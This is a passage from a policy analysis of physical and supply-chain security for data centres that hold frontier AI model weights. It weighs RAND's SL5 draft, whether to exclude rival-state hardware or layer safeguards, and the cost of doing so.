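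A standard also needs someone to check compliance. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared rules enforced by government, security conditions for selling to the government, certification by an industry body, and voluntary cooperation. They expect government enforcement to give the most protection, including against other states, but to cost companies the most. They expect voluntary cooperation to cost companies the least but leave the most gaps. The case for government inspectors is strong for the threat in the SL5 draft, because companies' own security officers would be under pressure to approve buildings that had already cost billions.

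### Keep the rival out, or contain its parts?

The strictest policy is to keep frontier weights away from any site where a rival state has a role in the hardware, building, staff or ownership. RAND's SL5 comes close to this for hardware, since it accepts only extremely reliable suppliers. IAPS wants the US government to map data centres' supply chains and use trade rules to discourage Chinese components. The government could also use export licences to require foreign data centres to avoid Chinese parts if they want American chips.

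The main argument for exclusion is that safeguards may fail together. RAND's SL5 has eight independent layers of security. If each had a 50% chance of stopping an attack, the chance of all eight failing would be about 0.4%. But attestation, confidential computing, link encryption and tamper protection may all depend on the same accelerator. If its maker is hostile, a single backdoor could defeat all four, and counting them as separate layers would lead the weights' owner to overestimate their security.

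Excluding Chinese parts is also hard to carry out. A company cannot exclude parts whose origin it does not know, and American buyers would need at least a year or two to replace all their Chinese transceivers. A site with no Chinese parts would still be exposed to dishonest employees, flaws in American firmware and parts altered in transit. A strict rule might also push a company to use old equipment or an inferior supplier.

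Advocates of layered safeguards accept that some parts will remain doubtful and try to limit the damage those parts can do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting with NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and adding protections where AI networks need them. The SL5 draft also lets companies use other precautions when there are too few suppliers. Companies can add these safeguards sooner because they do not have to wait for new factories. But for as long as the safeguards are in use, researchers wait for approvals, some training becomes slower or impossible, and more specialists have to watch the system. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration.

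*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) concludes that adding controls to an ordinary data centre "has limited upside" and describes a purpose-built alternative with fixed software, no networking and few people on site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that companies could build secure sites for running finished models now, with proven technology. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and trials because they would be so restricted. They would not suit a company that changes its software daily or trains new models.

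The SL5 draft does not estimate what its requirements would cost. Governments may pay some of the expense. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the United States could protect AI systems from the most capable states if doing so became strategically important. Such a programme could pay for shared work, such as better accelerators, that no single AI company has enough reason to fund, though each company would still have to accept slower research.

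The two approaches can be combined, because most parts of a data centre never need to handle readable weights. Simple power transformers, and transceivers that carry only encrypted data, need relatively little trust. The accelerators, the devices that hold the encryption keys, the limit on outgoing data and the people who control them need much more. The server's main processor does too in today's Blackwell systems. Excluding a rival from these areas brings the most security for the cost.

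This division suits American companies better than Chinese ones. A Chinese company running its models on Nvidia's accelerators depends on a supplier from a rival state for the one part that has to read the weights, and a report signed by that supplier's chip will not reassure it. It can use Chinese accelerators, which may be slower or harder to get, or keep the Nvidia machines on an isolated network, with Chinese-made equipment limiting what data can leave. Isolation would make the weights much harder to steal, but the company would still rely on Nvidia for correct results.
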